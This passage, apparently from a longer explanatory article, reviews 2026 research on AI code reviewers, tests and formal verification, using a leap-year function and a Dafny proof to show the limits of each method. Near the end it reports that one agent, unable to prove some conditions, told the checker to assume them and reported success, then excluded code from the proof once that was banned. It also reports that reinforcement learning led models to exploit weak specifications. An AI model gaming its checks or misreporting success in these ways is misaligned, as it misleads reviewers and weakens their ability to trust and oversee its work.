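*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) also found that models, including GPT-4o, rejected many correct programs. Even when the models' verdicts were right, their reasons could be misleading. On one set of faulty programs, GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in 98 percent of cases but named the right type of bug in only 59 percent.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated that study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed short Python and Java programs, each either correct or containing one bug.

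| Request to the model | Wrong programs approved | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.8% | 5.9% |

When a model correctly rejected a program and proposed a fix, the fixed version passed the tests 93 percent of the time. According to AI judges, nearly all the explanations identified the real bug.

A false approval rate of 1 percent is far below the 30 to 48 percent that Wen and colleagues measured in students. But the students judged harder problems, and the programs in Farrag's study come from collections that have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Farrag didn't ask people to review the same programs.

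When most code is correct, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a team submits 100 programs, 10 of which have a bug, and asks the AI for explanations and fixes. At the rates in the table, the AI rejects nearly all 10 faulty programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so one rejection in three is wrong. If only one of the 100 has a bug, the AI rejects about 6 correct programs and at most one faulty one.

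*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in code that describes computer chips. Twelve models judged 114 pairs of modules, each pair with a correct and a faulty version. Eleven of the twelve approved at most 3.5 percent of the faulty modules, but they rejected 2 to 59 percent of the correct ones, depending on the model. Some rejections were based on requirements that weren't in the specification.

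Most of the faults in this experiment were real mistakes by AI models. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud also had versions with an artificial fault, such as a swapped operator. The twelve models together missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial fault changes one visible detail, while an AI's own mistake sits in code that it generated to look right. If so, AI reviewers have some of the same trouble with plausible code that people do, and experiments with artificial faults overstate how well they catch real ones.

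Asking the same model several times didn't help. In more than nine cases out of ten, all five attempts gave the same verdict, so a majority vote usually repeated the model's mistakes. Some of the weaker models gave a verdict first and then contradicted it in their explanation. Requiring them to reason before giving a verdict helped more, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70 to 86 percent.

### Finding bugs in whole projects

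In these experiments, the model only had to judge one short program. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the harder task of finding the bugs in 20 real software projects as they stood on January 1, 2025. It compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that were probably present on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

When an agent searched a whole project at once, it found less than 1 percent of these bugs. Dividing each project into small groups of files raised the figure roughly tenfold, and the best result was 20.8 percent. At most 8.1 percent of an agent's findings matched a bug that maintainers had fixed, but most of the others were also real, according to a panel of AI judges that confirmed about 85 percent of the findings it checked. A person who graded a sample mostly agreed with the panel.

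Agents and maintainers therefore found largely different bugs. Agents reported more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Such bugs made up 18 percent of their fixes but only 8 percent of the agents' findings. The leap-year function's missing rule about 400 is one example. The comparison doesn't show that people would have found these bugs by reading, since maintainers can also learn about a bug when the software fails in use.

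False alarms have already caused problems for maintainers. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the widely used program curl stopped rewarding bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. In the paper's own work, more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security flaw, even though some had been instructed to argue against it. A single test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

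Running code can also make AI reviewers safer to use as a filter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compared ways of sorting 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs and 160 false alarms. When the AI agent Codex made the final decision, it dismissed 124 of the false alarms but also 18 of the real bugs. In another system, a model only prepared the code around each warning for a separate analysis tool, and the tool's result determined whether the warning was dismissed. That system dismissed 102 false alarms and none of the real bugs.

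### What tests can and can't replace

Tests check what a program returns, which doesn't depend on long names, confident comments or anything else about how the code looks. Reviewer fatigue doesn't affect the results either, however many times the tests run. A good set of tests can therefore replace much of the tracing that reviewers do by hand.

Knowing what a program should return is harder than running the tests. A computer can run the leap-year function on every year from 1 to 4000 in an instant, but someone has to supply the correct answers. If both the function and those answers ignore the rule about 400, all 4,000 tests will pass. Philipp (2026) warns in *The Prover Is the Judge* that when one agent writes both the program and the tests, a single mistaken belief can shape both, and the tests will still pass.

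An independent source of answers avoids this. Python comes with its own leap-year function, and comparing the two would expose the bug at the year 400. But people write most new software because no trusted version exists, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Tests can also contain bugs. Consider this one:

```python
def run_tests():
    assert is_leap(2024)
    assert is_leap(2000)
```

Each `assert` stops the program with an error if the function returns False. The second line would catch the leap-year bug, but this code defines `run_tests` and never calls it. The file therefore runs without an error, and a tool that only looks for errors would report success. Farrag found this fault in the test code released with Jin and Chen's study, where the tests for one of the three collections of programs defined their checks but never ran them.

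Farrag also investigated supposedly correct programs that the AI reviewers had rejected, and found inputs that exposed defects in 79 of them. These programs had passed the audit, which relied mainly on the strongest public tests. In these cases, an AI reading the code noticed defects that the tests had missed.

Professional test suites also miss bugs. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examined fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used in the maintainers' experiment. The model wrote the fixes without seeing the benchmark's tests, and about a quarter of those that passed every test still gave a wrong result for some input.

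### Trusting code that nobody has read

Formal verification can cover every possible input at once. A person or an AI writes the specification in a precise language, then writes a proof that the program always meets it, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

If the proof is valid, nobody has to follow the code to know that it meets the specification, even if the code has meaningless names and fifty flags. People still have to trust the specification, the software that checks the proof, and the tools that turn the program into machine instructions. But many programs share the same checker and tools, so experts can examine those once with great care.

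A machine-checked proof is most useful when the specification is much simpler than the program. For example, to review a program that quickly tests whether large numbers are prime, a person could read the one-line definition of a prime and leave the theorems behind the test to the proof checker.

Until recently, verification took too much work for most software. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took eleven person-years to verify. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that proofs are often three to ten times as long as the code. Developers have therefore mostly verified small, critical components, such as encryption software.

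### A correct proof of the wrong leap-year rule

Here is the nested leap-year function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

```dafny
predicate LeapRule(year: nat) {
  year % 4 == 0 && year % 100 != 0
}

method IsLeap(year: nat) returns (result: bool)
  ensures result <==> LeapRule(year)
{
  var skip := false;
  result := false;
  if year % 4 == 0 {
    if year % 100 == 0 { skip := true; }
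    if !skip { result := true; }
  }
}
```

`LeapRule` is the specification. The line that starts with `ensures` requires the method to return true exactly when `LeapRule` is true. The proof needs only three cases:

- If the year isn't divisible by 4, the method returns false, and the rule is false.
- If it is divisible by both 4 and 100, `skip` becomes true, so the method returns false. The rule is false too.
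- If it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, the method returns true, and so does the rule.

Every year belongs to one of these cases, so the proof covers every year, including those nobody would think to test. The proof is valid, but the method still gives the wrong answer for 2000 because the specification and the code leave out the same rule.

With the correct specification, the second line would read:

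```dafny
  year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0)
```

Now the second case fails. For a year divisible by 400, the method returns false when the rule requires true, so Dafny would report that it can't prove the method correct, and the programmer would learn about the bug without running any tests.

The checker can't determine which of the two specifications is right, because it has no access to the calendar or to what the programmer wanted. *claimcheck* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. It should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

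### AI-written verified software

AI agents have made proofs much less work for people to produce. Philipp, who works at a German security company, used agents running on GPT-5.5, and later Claude Opus 4.8, to write and verify about 78,000 lines of encryption and communication software. Philipp set the direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for them. The checker confirmed 49,280 conditions, including some for one component that a person had written.

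One encryption component took roughly six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp calls this comparison illustrative because it covers a single component.

For most of the software, the proofs covered less than the word "verified" might suggest. They established that a program would never fail in certain ways, such as by reading past the end of a list, but not that it calculated the right result. Only a few components had proofs of that. Two bugs show the difference:

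- An encryption routine always used two bits per number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.
- A routine for secure connections combined two values in the wrong order when it calculated the keys. The connection seemed to work until the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent program.

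In both cases, every proof was valid. No specification had covered the faulty behaviour, and tests caught what the proofs had missed.

The agents also tried to get around the checker. When one agent couldn't prove some of the conditions, it inserted commands that told the checker to assume they were true, then reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and banned it, but the agent then excluded many parts of the code from the proof. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, so Philipp couldn't ban it outright. Someone reviewing verified software therefore has to check what the proof leaves out or assumes.

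Training can encourage similar behaviour. Tan rewarded open models for writing Dafny programs that passed the checker, and the reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. Part of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications, for example by satisfying the wording without solving the problem. After Tan removed the weak tasks, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. A stronger checker wouldn't have prevented the exploitation, because the flaw was in the criteria for the reward, as it was with Wen and colleagues' two-test reward.

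Ma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85 percent of the problems without a formal specification and 95 percent when given a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and the most common fault was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. The method is also limited because the checker can't process ordinary Python. It verifies a translation instead, and nothing proves that the translation matches the real code.

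### Reading the specification

Some researchers support Jain's proposal that people review specifications instead of code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that formal specifications are the only check that can keep up once developers stop reviewing code. The participants in a discussion reported in *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) thought that judging whether a specification matches what users want would become a defining human skill.

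How much reading this saves depends on the problem. The specification of a fast sorting program is far shorter than the program, but `LeapRule` contains everything difficult about the leap-year function. A reviewer who has forgotten the rule about 400 is no more likely to miss its absence in the code than in the specification. Names can mislead here too, since `LeapRule` sounds like the complete rule even if it leaves part out.

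AI can help people with this reading. *claimcheck* describes a method in which a model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request. The request is withheld because a model that has read "sort a list" tends to describe the specification as sorting, even if it does something else. For the faulty leap-year specification, the translation would be something like "true for years divisible by 4 but not by 100", which is easy to compare with a calendar.

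Some evidence suggests that human review catches errors that proofs miss. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 errors in the specifications for a set of 300 programming problems. Human reviewers found 12 of them, including 9 where a computer had already accepted a proof based on the wrong specification. The reviewers missed the other 2, which were found only when an attempted proof failed.
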